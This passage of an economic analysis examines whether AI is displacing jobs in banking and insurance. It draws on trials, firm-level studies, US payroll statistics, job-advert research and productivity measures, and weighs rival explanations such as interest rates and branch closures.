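AI tools can extract names, dates and amounts from contracts, forms and identity documents, and flag anything missing or inconsistent. Staff resolve the doubtful cases and approve the results, for which the bank remains legally responsible.

The closest controlled test of document work in finance is a small trial at Ireland's central bank, which also supervises the country's banks. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports that 143 staff, about 7% of the workforce, took part. On a task that involved understanding documents, staff with generative AI finished 34% faster and scored 17% higher for quality than staff without it. On a data analysis task, they were no faster and their answers scored 12% lower for quality. These were set exercises, so the trial does not show how much time staff would save in an ordinary week.

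There is even less evidence for identity checks. Citigroup uses AI in approving account openings and has cut staff in related teams, but it has not published the number of checks per employee. The share of cases that software clears would be a poor substitute for that figure, because the easy cases take the least time. Suppose a team handles 1,000 applications, of which 800 take five minutes each and 200 take 40 minutes each. Software that cleared all 800 easy cases would automate 80% of applications but save only 4,000 of the team's 12,000 minutes, or a third of the work.

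### Credit memos

A credit memo sets out a borrower's finances and recommends whether to lend. In commercial lending, AI can gather the documents, extract the figures and put them into the required format. A loan officer then checks the draft, considers what the figures leave out and makes the recommendation. American Banker's *How AI is changing banking jobs* quotes Abbott, who leads Accenture's work with banks, as saying that this could free an officer to look at 20 loans instead of 10. That would halve the time per loan, but it is only an estimate of what is possible.

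Several randomised trials should produce better numbers. In *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, Su (2025) registered a trial in which a random group of loan officers could use an AI assistant trained on the bank's past lending and others could not. It was due to end in September 2026. *Generative AI and Productivity in the Global South* is testing a tool for loan officers across 40 matched pairs of bank branches until the end of 2027. *Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations* tests whether a designated colleague in each branch helps others make good use of a credit-assessment tool that their bank has already introduced.

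A fourth trial, *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* (2026), involves more than 700 relationship managers in Mexico and Spain. All of them have AI tools, but only those in some branches receive training. The trial will measure the effect of the training, so a bank could not use its result to justify replacing people with the tools.

Faster credit work may also lead to more lending. *U.S. Banks' Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending* finds that banks using more AI lent to small firms farther away, charged those borrowers lower interest rates and had fewer defaults among them. The study used banks' distance from AI suppliers to separate the effect of AI from other differences between banks. A bank that finds more good borrowers has more memos to write, which uses up some of the time the tool saves.

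### Pitchbooks and other office documents

A pitchbook is the presentation investment bankers use to win a client's business. AI can draft the slides, company summaries and market background, but bankers still choose the argument, check the figures and persuade the client. The evidence on pitchbooks is mostly anecdotal. Fortune (2026) quotes a banker in the United Arab Emirates who used Microsoft's Copilot for a last-minute pitch and joked that he might not be needed in five to ten years.

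The nearest large trial covers ordinary office work. Microsoft randomly chose some of more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms to get access to the Copilot built into Word, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) found that those with access completed some core tasks faster, with larger time savings in creating documents. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) summarises another large study in which regular users spent 31% less time on email each week, but no less time in meetings. It also cites a study of eleven occupations in Denmark in which chatbot users reported saving 2.8% of their working hours.

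These results can be consistent, because a large time saving on one task may be a small saving over the whole week. An early experiment on professional writing, which Rice and Guerrini cite, found that people using AI took 40% less time. If writing that suits AI takes up 7% of someone's week, cutting that time by 40% saves 2.8% of the week.

Studies of individual workers can also miss extra work for their colleagues. American Banker's *How banks can avoid the dangers of AI-generated 'workslop'* warns that when one employee saves time with AI, the person who receives the work may have to spend longer correcting it. If an analyst saves an hour on a draft and a senior banker spends 40 extra minutes checking it, the bank has probably lost money, because the senior banker's time costs more.

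Banks are cutting their intakes of junior analysts by as much as two-thirds, according to Fortune. The measured labour savings on office work are all far smaller, so the cuts must be based on expectations of better tools or on reasons other than AI.

### Software development and reconciliation

Coding tools write, test and correct software, while developers decide what to build, review the code and are responsible for it when it fails. In field trials summarised by Rice and Guerrini, developers with AI assistants completed 26% more tasks, equivalent to about 21% less time per task. Raymond and Dillon's study of Copilot found that firms hired fewer developers after adopting it, so a smaller development team at Barclays is plausible. These studies mostly cover assistants that suggest code as a person types. Newer agents carry out whole tasks and may save far more, but banks must still test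 and approve changes to the systems that hold customers' money.

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same transactions, such as a bank's own ledger and another bank's statement, and explaining any differences. Conventional software has matched the routine entries for decades. AI can suggest why the remaining entries do not match, and staff then investigate and correct them. Good public measurements of the time this saves are lacking, and the Irish trial's data task suggests that savings on reading documents may not carry over to work with figures. Crosman (2026), in *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs*, reports that banks are freezing hiring in some areas as they deploy more AI. A freeze is evidence that managers expect to need fewer people, though they may be wrong.

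### From hours saved to jobs lost

A saving on one task has to pass through several steps before it becomes a job cut. Suppose a bank department has 100 staff, and a tool saves 20% of the time on tasks that make up 40% of each person's job:

capacity freed = 40% × 20% = 8%

If the amount of work stays the same, 92 people can now do it, and the bank can cut eight jobs. If the work grows, the number changes:

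staff needed = 100 × (1 + growth in work) × 0.92

| Growth in work | Staff needed without the tool | Staff needed with the tool | Change from today's 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 92 | −8 |
| 5% | 105 | 96.6 | −3.4 |
| 10% | 110 | 101.2 | +1.2 |

With 5% growth the department can lose about three people, and with about 8.7% growth it can lose none. In every row, though, the bank needs at least eight fewer people than it would without the tool.

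Bankers seem to expect growth of this kind. Abbott told American Banker that banks could cut call-centre jobs but would rather use the time to sell customers more products. Fortune reported in December 2025 that many of the banks one expert spoke to wanted higher productivity so that they would not have to hire "the next 100 people".

The calculation also assumes that the bank can pool the freed time. A call centre can do this because any agent can take the next call. But if the 100 staff work in 20 branches of five people, the tool frees 0.4 of a person in each branch, which is not enough for any branch to cut a job. Queues would be shorter, or staff would have more time for other work, but the bank's wage bill would not change. And if only half the staff use the tool, the 8% becomes 4%.

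If everyone at a bank of 93,000 people, the size of Barclays, saved the 2.8% of working time that Danish chatbot users reported, and the bank could pool all of it, the saving would equal about 2,600 jobs. That is roughly half of the 5,000 jobs Barclays plans to cut in 2026. Such tools could easily save enough time to cover Bank of America's 0.5% reduction, but nowhere near enough for Block's cut of nearly 40%. Standard Chartered's plan to remove more than 15% of its support staff by 2030 would need savings about twice the 8% in the example, assuming no growth in work. Specialised tools could well save that much by 2030, but the trials so far do not establish that they will.

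### What happened at firms that adopted AI

Firm-level studies avoid these assumptions by looking for the effect in companies' accounts and workforce numbers. Their results include demand growth, pooling and the time staff spend correcting errors, but it is harder to separate the effect of AI from everything else a firm is doing.

Rice and Guerrini, economists at the Central Bank of Ireland and the European Central Bank, used a language model to classify whether firms were deploying AI or only talking about it, based on earnings-call transcripts from 13,331 listed firms between 2010 and 2025. Firms counted as sustained adopters after two consecutive quarters of deployment. They matched 1,296 adopters to firms in the same sector with similar size, growth and profits that never became adopters.

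After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, employment grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly at adopters than at the matched firms (95% confidence interval roughly 0.1 to 1.3 points). Revenue per employee grew about 1.6 points faster, though this result is only marginally significant. Before ChatGPT, revenue per employee had grown more slowly at adopters, and there was no clear effect on employment.

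Rice and Guerrini interpret the change as the start of labour substitution. Their evidence for a change is fairly strong for productivity but weaker for employment, because the earlier employment estimate already showed a slowdown of 0.3 points and the two estimates are too imprecise to tell apart. A firm that planned to shrink anyway might also start talking to its investors about AI, and the study would then attribute its slower hiring to AI. Rice and Guerrini list such hidden restructuring plans among their caveats. AI washing could therefore distort this kind of study as well as press releases.

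The study gives no separate estimate for finance, though its classifier counted a customer-service chatbot pilot at the Indian insurance group Max Financial Services as AI adoption. If employment at a bank of 93,000 people grew 0.7 points more slowly, the bank would have about 650 fewer staff after a year than it otherwise would. Over the whole period, the employment effect was concentrated among medium-sized firms and was not distinguishable from zero among large ones, so 650 may be too high for a big bank.

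*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) examines firms' spending on freelancers, not payrolls. It uses records from Ramp, the business payments company where Stevens works, to track what firms spent from 2021 to 2025 on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr, and on the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in the spring of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

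The firms that relied most on freelancers before ChatGPT's release made the largest cuts to freelance spending. For each dollar they cut, they spent about three cents more on AI. The next group spent 30 cents more on AI per dollar cut. Stevens interprets this as firms replacing labour with cheap AI, but some may have hired employees to do the work, or stopped needing it. His figures leave out the cost of staff who run the AI systems. The most exposed firms also had unusually high freelance spending in late 2021, so some of the later fall may be a return to normal. And because AI's share of spending rose by over five times as much as the freelance share fell, most of the money for AI must have come from elsewhere.

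Stevens does not report results for finance. The nearest parallel is Klarna, which reduced its outside customer service agents before AI could have had much effect on its own headcount. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* explains why firms might cut contractors first. A firm can let their contracts expire without paying severance, and their work usually consists of well-defined tasks.

In a follow-up, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked Ramp's records to online professional profiles for 21,559 US firms, and compared firms that began paying for AI with firms that did so later. Headcount at the heaviest adopters rose about 10% over two years, almost entirely because of technology and media companies. In finance and insurance, it fell 3% among heavy adopters and rose 6% among light ones, but neither change was statistically significant. The interval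 for heavy adopters runs from a fall of about 17% to a rise of about 14%, so it rules out neither large cuts nor strong growth. Heavy adopters across all industries averaged only 27 employees, so the result is of little use for judging a bank with 200,000.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) includes large financial companies. The researchers used a language model to score what each company in the S&P 500, an index of the largest US listed companies, wrote about AI in its annual reports from 2016 to 2025. The scores run from 1, for no evidence of adoption, to 5, for AI deeply embedded across the business. Companies face legal penalties for misleading statements in these reports, so they have more reason to be careful than in a press release. The table converts the 2025 percentages into numbers of companies.

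| Level of AI adoption in 2025 | Banks | Insurers | Other financial firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: No evidence of adoption | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2: Exploring | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 3: Pilot | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| 4: Used in production | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 5: Deeply integrated | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 23 | 41 |

Only one of the 13 banks had reached production use, and none had integrated AI deeply. This is strong evidence against large-scale substitution at US banks by the end of 2025, but the "pilot" label for level 3 makes it look stronger than it is. That level includes any company that has built AI into specific products or processes without stressing the financial effect. The payments company Fiserv, for example, scored 3 in 2024 while using AI for customer service and fraud prevention. A bank could therefore have AI answering thousands of calls a day and remain at level 3 if its report did not emphasize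 the savings.

Yu and colleagues do not estimate the effect on staffing for finance alone. Among all firms outside technology, those at adoption levels 2 to 4 employed around 2% to 6% fewer people than firms with minimal adoption, while those at level 5 employed about 20% more. Revenue per employee was not clearly linked to adoption. The researchers describe these results as correlations and suspect that large firms adopt AI more readily, which would explain the 20% difference even if AI created no jobs.

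### Whether the tools were ready

In January 2026, Forrester's *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* argued that many companies announcing AI layoffs did not have "mature, vetted AI applications" to fill the roles. Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* gives the firm's evidence. Clients regularly told Forrester that their chief executive wanted to replace 20% of staff with AI and asked how to do it. When analysts asked whether they had a suitable application ready, nine times out of ten the clients said no and had not even started.

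The figure comes from conversations, not a survey, and the clients were a skewed group, because a company that already had a working system would have had less reason to ask Forrester how to replace its staff. Still, the annual reports Yu and colleagues scored suggest that Forrester was broadly right about large US banks in 2025. Forrester also pointed out that US labour productivity had grown 2.2% a year since ChatGPT's release, against 1.8% before, according to the trade publication Channel Dive. Replacing workers on a large scale should have raised growth by more. That argument is weaker for finance, because even a large gain at the banks would barely move the national figure.

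Like Mousavizadeh and Ayles's argument, the objection is stronger against claims that AI has already replaced workers than against claims that firms are cutting jobs because they expect it to. Forrester itself expects automation and AI to remove 6.1% of US jobs, about 10.4 million, by 2030.

AI has also improved greatly since Forrester collected its evidence. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its Claude Fable 5.2 model scored 41.3%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

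After a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, Forrester's objection may not apply to later cuts, depending on what tools the firm had. The claim that AI could do a large part of a job was hard to believe in October 2025 but is much easier to believe now. However, freelance projects differ from most bank work. A freelancer receives a brief and delivers a finished product, while a compliance officer works with confidential records in old computer systems, where a mistake can bring a fine. Even the best model fell short on nearly six projects in ten, and a bank would need people to find the failures.

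Block cut its staff in February 2026 and Barclays announced its programme in October, both before Anthropic released the 41.3% result. Neither company could have already replaced staff with that model, though either could have correctly predicted that something like it was coming. Banks also take months to approve a new system, so the tools they use are usually some way behind the best available.

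As AI tools improve, they cause a larger share of job cuts, so a firm's claim that AI caused its cuts is more likely to be true. In the earlier invented example, the chance rose from 22% to 71% when AI's true share of cuts went from 10% to 50%. But better tools also make AI a more convincing excuse for cuts made for other reasons. If firms named AI for 70% of those other cuts instead of 40%, the chance at the 50% share would be only 59%. Checking a particular bank's claim would still require workload figures of the kind that Wells Fargo has not published.

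## Payrolls, job adverts and workforce records

Researchers without banks' workload figures can use records from government agencies, payroll processors and job sites, which show how many people firms employ and whom they are trying to hire. These records do not depend on the reason a firm gives for a cut, but they do not show why the cut happened either. To measure AI's effect, researchers need a comparison that separates it from everything else that changed at the same time, and they mostly disagree about which comparison does that.

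### Insurers lost far more jobs than banks

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects payroll records from about 119,000 businesses and public bodies each month. Employment in financial activities, which includes real estate as well as finance and insurance, peaked in May 2025. By November 2026 it had fallen by 129,000, or about 1.4%, according to the bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026). The table excludes real estate and uses the bureau's October figures, which split finance by industry.

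| Industry | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers and related businesses | 3,007,500 | 2,917,800 | −89,700 | −3.0% |
| Commercial banks | 1,372,300 | 1,346,200 | −26,100 | −1.9% |
| Credit unions and savings institutions | 415,200 | 421,400 | +6,200 | +1.5% |
| Lenders that do not take deposits | 496,100 | 488,500 | −7,600 | −1.5% |
| Loan brokers, payment processors and similar | 279,400 | 272,000 | −7,400 | −2.6% |
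| Securities firms and funds | 1,147,700 | 1,176,800 | +29,100 | +2.5% |
| All finance and insurance, including the central bank | 6,737,800 | 6,640,800 | −97,000 | −1.4% |

The fall in jobs at insurers and related businesses equals about nine-tenths of the finance sector's net loss, though most of the argument about AI and finance jobs concerns banks. *Payrolls stall in November as insurers cut jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that November was their 13th straight month of losses. By early October the industry had lost more jobs than between 2008 and 2011, according to Sellers' *Insurance job losses now worse than the financial crisis* (2026).

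The earlier losses came during and after a deep recession. In November 2026 the US unemployment rate was 4.0%, lower than a year before, so a weak economy is a poor explanation this time. A cause particular to insurance is more likely, and AI is one candidate. Another is a possible fall in the number of people taking out health insurance, which belongs to this category. With fewer policies, insurers would have fewer claims to process even without AI.

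Wells Fargo's headcount fell by about 17,000 in the year to September. If most of those jobs were in the United States, the bank's long-running cost programme could account for more than half of the fall in employment at commercial banks. Credit unions and savings institutions, which face the same interest rates and serve many of the same customers, added jobs. So did securities firms and funds, whose analysts do much of the reading and writing that AI does well. These firms might have hired more people without AI, but their growth counts against the prediction that jobs will disappear wherever AI could do the work.

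The losses accelerated during 2026. Finance and insurance employment outside the central bank fell by 19,700 in the twelve months to February, according to KBRA Financial Intelligence's *Latest Payrolls Data Suggests Bank Job Cuts May Continue* (2026). It fell by 95,600 in the twelve months to October.

In a July story that Carrier Management carried, Bloomberg calculated that the financial activities and information sectors together were losing an average of 28,000 jobs a month in 2026. The information sector, which covers telecoms, publishing, film and web search, lost 119,000 jobs in the year to October, and financial activities lost 99,000, so more than half of the combined loss over that year was outside finance.

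Job losses then slowed. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) gives losses of 10,000 in financial activities and 7,000 in information over the three months to November, or less than 6,000 a month combined. AI models improved a great deal over the same months, so if AI were the main cause, the losses would probably have grown. However, firms take time to adopt new models, and three months is a short period.

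The payroll figures also have weaknesses, because the bureau classifies jobs by what each worksite mainly does. Contractors supplied to a bank by an outside firm usually count as business services, and programmers may leave the finance count without losing their jobs if their bank moves them to a separate technology office.

Revisions may also reduce the decline in the monthly figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts its monthly estimates once a year to match nearly complete counts from unemployment insurance tax records. Its figures on job gains and losses, which come from those records, add up to a net gain of 3,000 jobs in financial activities over the four quarters to March 2026, according to its *Financial Activities*.

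### Mortgages, branches and the choice of baseline

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. US mortgage rates rose from roughly 3% to 7% that year, which raises the monthly payment on a 30-year, $300,000 loan from about $1,265 to $1,996. Almost nobody would refinance a 3% loan at 7%, so lenders that had hired people to process refinancing no longer had work for them. Wolf Street describes mortgage lending and brokering as "totally crushed" from 2022.

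Processing a mortgage application involves gathering documents, checking income and filling in forms, all of which AI can help with. A study that compared loan processors with branch managers after 2022 would find that the processors fared worse, and might attribute the effect of interest rates to AI.

Higher interest rates fit the slowdown of 2023 better than the job losses of 2026. The bureau estimates that the amount of labour used in financial activities grew by 1.6% in 2021, 3.1% in 2022 and 0.6% in 2023, then shrank by 0.3% in 2024. But the number of jobs peaked in May 2025, three years after rates began to rise, and the steepest losses came later still. Mortgage lenders may have cut more staff in 2026, but most of the jobs lost that year were in insurance.

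The size of the job shortfall depends heavily on the baseline. Finance lost 103,000 jobs in the year to November 2026. If it had kept growing at its 2021 rate, it would have added about 147,000, so it ended the year about 250,000 jobs below that trend. But 2021 was a year of cheap mortgages and heavy hiring, and few people would expect that growth to last. Against a flat baseline, the shortfall is 103,000. It is smaller still if finance would have shrunk slowly anyway, as Pim Hilbers of BCG said banks had been doing for a decade.

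Branch closures and staff cuts in the remaining branches could account for the whole fall in jobs at commercial banks. Wells Fargo closed a net 56 branches in the year to June 2026, or 1.4% of its network. If every commercial bank did the same and half of all bank staff worked in branches, closures would remove about 9,000 jobs. Cutting staff in the remaining branches by 2.5% would remove another 17,000, for a total of about the 26,100 jobs in the table. The 2.5% assumption is modest, since Barclays reported a cut of about 10% in staff per branch. This calculation does not establish that branch changes were the cause, but it shows that a fall of this size could have happened without AI.

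### Slower hiring and unreplaced leavers

Ryan Nunn, director of research at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, told Bloomberg that layoffs in financial activities had not risen unusually in 2026. He thought AI might be affecting employment first through attrition and slower hiring, but he did not yet see an impact.

Employers in financial activities lost an average of about 196,000 workers a month between June and August 2026 through resignations, retirements and dismissals, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At that rate, about 2.3 million people would leave in a year. The sector shrank by 103,000 in the twelve months to November, so employers could have produced the whole decline by not replacing about one in 23 of the people who left. Turnover is lower at a large bank, since the category also includes property managers and car rental desks, but a bank can also shrink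 by not replacing people who leave.

Counts of announced cuts missed most of the decline in insurance jobs. Challenger counted 13,921 announced cuts at insurers in the first eleven months of 2026, while payrolls at insurers and related businesses fell by almost 90,000 in the year to October. A steady loss of about 7,500 jobs a month looks more like restraint in hiring than a few large rounds of layoffs.

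The bureau also separates the jobs that growing workplaces add from those that shrinking or closing ones lose. In financial activities, job losses fell from 403,000 in spring 2025 to 392,000 in the first quarter of 2026, but job gains fell further, from 406,000 to 369,000. The sector shrank because expansion slowed, which supports Nunn's reading. But the evidence covers a single quarter, and gains had been 407,000 in the quarter before.

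Former finance workers have not ended up unemployed in large numbers. In October 2026 the unemployment rate among people who last worked in financial activities was 2.3%, against 3.9% for all workers. Some will have retired or moved to other industries. The rate would be higher if banks and insurers had dismissed tens of thousands of people who then could not find work, although individuals can still face hardship when the average rate is low. Bloomberg spoke to Bill Matonte, a software engineer whom Citigroup laid off in April. He had found the Citigroup job in six weeks in 2025, but his search in 2026 had already lasted months.

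Slow hiring is also hard to interpret. Finance and insurance openings more than doubled in a year while hiring barely moved, according to *Insurance job openings surge to 443,000 even as insurers keep cutting staff* (Sellers, 2026). Employers that no longer needed people would be unlikely to advertise so many vacancies. They may be looking for scarce skills, perhaps to build AI systems, or advertising jobs they don't urgently need to fill. If an insurer loses a claims clerk and advertises for a data engineer, its payroll falls and its vacancies rise.

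### What job adverts reveal

Job adverts should respond to AI sooner than payrolls, because a firm can stop advertising long before its headcount changes. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, Federal Reserve, first published March 2026) compared adverts collected by Lightcast with the Census Bureau's survey of which businesses use AI. It found no reduction in adverts in industries or firms with more AI adoption, and concluded that AI had not caused even a modest part of the national slowdown in adverts after the pandemic recovery.

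This is better evidence than a study of exposure, because Liu and Webber measured adoption. Its weakness is that they counted all of a firm's adverts together. Suppose a bank that used to post 100 adverts, 30 of them for clerical jobs, halves the clerical adverts and posts 15 more for engineers. The total is still 100, so they would find no effect. Liu and Webber themselves note that any large fall in some occupations has so far been offset by adverts for others.

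Studies that separate occupations can detect such a shift. Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, in *Across the Atlantic*, cite research by Chen, Srinivasan and Zakerinia which found that generative AI reduced demand for workers in occupations prone to automation and increased it where AI mainly assists people. The fall in demand matters more to a bank's clerks, since new adverts for engineers are of little use to them.

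*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, combines Lightcast adverts with estimates of each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how much of its work AI could do or assist. It tests whether adverts fell more for exposed occupations than for others after ChatGPT's release. Hiring slowed overall in that period, so a fall in adverts for bank clerks would be evidence of AI's effect only if it were larger than the fall in less exposed occupations.

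Adverts are also an imperfect guide to hiring. Openings in finance doubled while hiring stayed flat. If firms advertise jobs but fill them slowly or never, a study of adverts will miss a decline in recruitment.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns early-career workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same employers for five years, comparing workers of different ages in the same occupations. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reproduces their results for customer service representatives and software developers. Employment of early-career workers in these occupations fell notably after ChatGPT's release, while employment of older workers held steady or grew.

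Finance employs many people in both occupations, so the finding is directly relevant. Junior staff also do much of the routine research, analysis and drafting that AI can now do, and some banks have hired fewer junior analysts. But ADP's records cover employers in every industry, and the brief has no separate result for banks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm by checking whether occupations exposed to AI shrank more than other jobs at the same employer. If a bank had a bad year and cut every department by 5%, their method would remove that effect. It deals less well with shocks to particular occupations. When mortgage refinancing dried up, for example, lenders needed fewer loan processors but just as many auditors, so job losses caused by higher interest rates could still look like the effect of AI in a comparison within the bank.

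Critics have focused on timing. SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve raised rates but before ChatGPT appeared. Remote work may also have contributed, because it makes new staff harder to train and so experienced recruits more attractive. The AI models of 2022 were also too limited to have replaced many people.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded by adding controls for other explanations, after which the decline among entry-level workers is not notable until 2024. This weakens the original claim about 2022 but makes the later one more credible, because by 2024 firms had better models and were using them more widely. The brief, whose three authors include the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics until August 2025, concludes that AI may be partly responsible for the tough market for young workers, but that its share is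 hard to isolate. Unemployment among recent graduates had reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

For finance, the implication is that AI's effect may be largest among people whom banks never hired.

Wider measures still show little effect from AI. Unemployment among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI rose by 0.77 percentage points after 2022, compared with 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. The brief also cites an October 2025 Yale Budget Lab study to support its statement that employment in highly exposed occupations had been fairly stable. A small group of young workers could fare badly without changing either measure much.

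### Exposure is not use

Many of these studies do not observe whether an employer uses AI. They score occupations by exposure instead. In one common version, which Bagnoli and colleagues set out, researchers sort tasks into three groups. A chatbot alone can at least halve the time that some tasks take, without loss of quality. Other tasks need additional software to achieve the same saving, and the rest gain less than that from either. The middle estimate of exposure is:

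exposure = share of tasks a chatbot can halve + ½ × share that also needs extra software

A loan clerk might spend 30% of the day on tasks a chatbot could halve, 40% on tasks that need extra software, and 30% on everything else. If tasks are weighted by time and those needing extra software count half, the clerk's exposure score is 50%, however much AI the bank uses. The bank would save 35% of the clerk's time if it used AI on every suitable task and each took half as long. It would save 15% with a chatbot alone, and nothing if its compliance department had not yet approved any tool.

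Bagnoli and colleagues used a different score to compare the United States and the European Union. They weighted tasks by their share of the working day, then rated exposure by the tone of news coverage about AI and those tasks. They chose news because it changes over time, while expert ratings stay fixed. Their score correlates only moderately (0.58) with the expert one. It is also a problem for studying AI washing, because if companies persuade journalists that AI is replacing bank clerks, clerks will score as more exposed, and a later fall in their numbers will seem to confirm the companies' claim.

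The employment data come from Revelio Labs, which compiles workforce records from online résumés and related sources, and cover large firms from January 2021 to October 2025. Early-career employment shrank after 2022 in both Europe and the United States, and it shrank more in the more exposed groups. With shocks to individual firms accounted for, the declines were similar in size in both regions. The declines were more closely associated with entry-level jobs in Europe, and were concentrated in large, highly exposed occupational groups in the United States.

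A similar decline in two places with different employment laws suggests a common cause. That cause could be AI, but it could also be higher interest rates, because the European Central Bank also began raising rates in 2022. Résumés are probably a better record of analysts and programmers than of call-centre staff, who have less reason to keep an online profile up to date.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. A study of Finland found small and statistically indistinguishable effects on employment and wages in the two years after ChatGPT's release. In the United Kingdom, employment fell mainly in junior positions, through reduced hiring. A large Danish study measured workers' AI use directly and linked it to their employers' records. According to SIEPR, it found that AI had changed how workers spent their time but had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings.

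The same confusion affects unemployment claims. According to Carrier Management, the California Policy Lab, a research centre, found that finance and insurance had the state's highest concentration of claims from workers in occupations highly exposed to AI. But office and administrative jobs make up a larger share of employment in finance than in any other major industry, so finance would probably rank near the top even if AI had eliminated no jobs. A larger rise in this concentration in finance than in other industries would be more informative.

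### Testing a stated reason against later staffing

Workforce records can also test an individual firm's explanation for its job cuts, because each cause should leave a different pattern in who works there a year or two later.

| Actual cause | What the firm's workforce should look like afterwards |
|---|---|
| Substitution | The occupations the tool serves shrink and stay small, with no matching growth at contractors |
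| Anticipatory cut | Exposed occupations shrink first, and the firm refills some posts if the tools disappoint |
| Funding cut | Cuts reach jobs that AI cannot do, while jobs in AI and data grow |
| Over-hiring | Cuts fall mostly on the teams that grew fastest in 2021 and 2022 |
| Relocation | The same occupations shrink in one country and grow in another |

If AI was the reason a bank cut customer service jobs, for instance, its customer service team in Manila should not be growing. The patterns can overlap because a firm may have several motives. A bank that automated some claims work and moved the rest abroad would match two rows.

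SIEPR links some recent layoffs to automation, and others to attempts to free up cash for AI investment or correct pandemic over-hiring. Human resources executives told researchers that AI's effects were clearer in merged roles and unfilled posts. Résumé records would show both, provided researchers compared a firm that had announced AI layoffs with similar firms that had not. Otherwise, an industry-wide drop in hiring would look like the firm's own decision.

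### The productivity test

Oxford Economics proposed a test that doesn't need data on individual firms. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, each remaining worker should be producing more.

If output grows by 2% a year and firms replace 3% of their staff with software, output per worker should grow by about 5%. Oxford Economics reported in January 2026 that it had found no such acceleration.

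Forrester cited a rise of 0.4 percentage points in annual US productivity growth. If the rise came entirely from AI replacing workers, AI would be replacing about 640,000 of the 159 million payroll jobs each year, more than four times the number of cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. The rise is therefore too small to fit predictions of millions of lost jobs, but large enough that every AI-attributed cut in Challenger's tally could be real.

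Output per hour in financial activities grew by 5.5% in 2021, fell by 0.2% in 2022, then grew by 4.1% in 2023 and 1.9% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Growth averaged 3.0% over the last two years and about 2.7% over the two before. These figures end before most AI-attributed bank cuts began. If AI had caused the entire 1.4% fall in finance and insurance jobs in the year to October 2026, it would have added about 1.4 points to productivity growth, which is too little to distinguish from the usual swings of several points from year to year.

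Timing also complicates the test, because firms that adopt a new technology often become less productive at first as they spend time and money reorganising. A bank could already be replacing some workers during this period while its measured productivity fell. Faster productivity growth would not prove that automation had replaced workers either, since a bank also raises output per worker when it dismisses people it did not need.

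### Why national totals hide changes in one industry

Finance and insurance account for about 4% of US payroll jobs. If AI removed 3% of them in a year, the loss would be about 200,000 jobs, or nearly 17,000 a month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change in total employment as statistically significant only when it reaches about 122,000. A large loss of jobs in one industry may therefore not be visible in the monthly total.

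Job growth in other sectors also hides the losses in finance. Health care and social assistance added 470,500 jobs in the year to November 2026, according to Wolf Street, more than four times the number that financial activities lost. Within finance, the 29,100 jobs that securities firms and funds added hide some of the losses at insurers and banks.

A finding that AI has not affected national employment is weak evidence about bank clerks. Heavy use of AI in an industry is also not enough to show that AI caused a fall in its employment. Finance is among the heaviest adopters, but it is also unusually sensitive to interest rates and was closing branches long before it adopted chatbots.

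### Following banks by the date they adopted AI

The most convincing study would follow individual banks before and after they introduced AI, and compare them with similar banks that did so later. Much of the data already exists. US banks report their staff numbers to regulators every quarter, along with detailed accounts, so a researcher could allow for mortgage lending and revenue. Branch records would help remove the effect of branch closures.

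The dates of adoption are harder to obtain. Banks announce AI tools when it suits them, which may be months before or after staff start using them. Some banks may also adopt AI as part of the hidden restructuring that Rice and Guerrini warned of. The study of small-business lending by US banks avoided this second problem by using banks' distance from AI suppliers, which should have little to do with their staffing plans. Applying the same method to the staff numbers in regulatory filings would come much closer to measuring AI's effect on bank employment.

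Supervisors already ask banks about the risks of the models they use. They could also ask each bank when it started using a tool, in which department, and how many people worked there before and after. Without this information, researchers have to infer adoption from press releases, annual reports or the tone of the news, all of which banks can influence.
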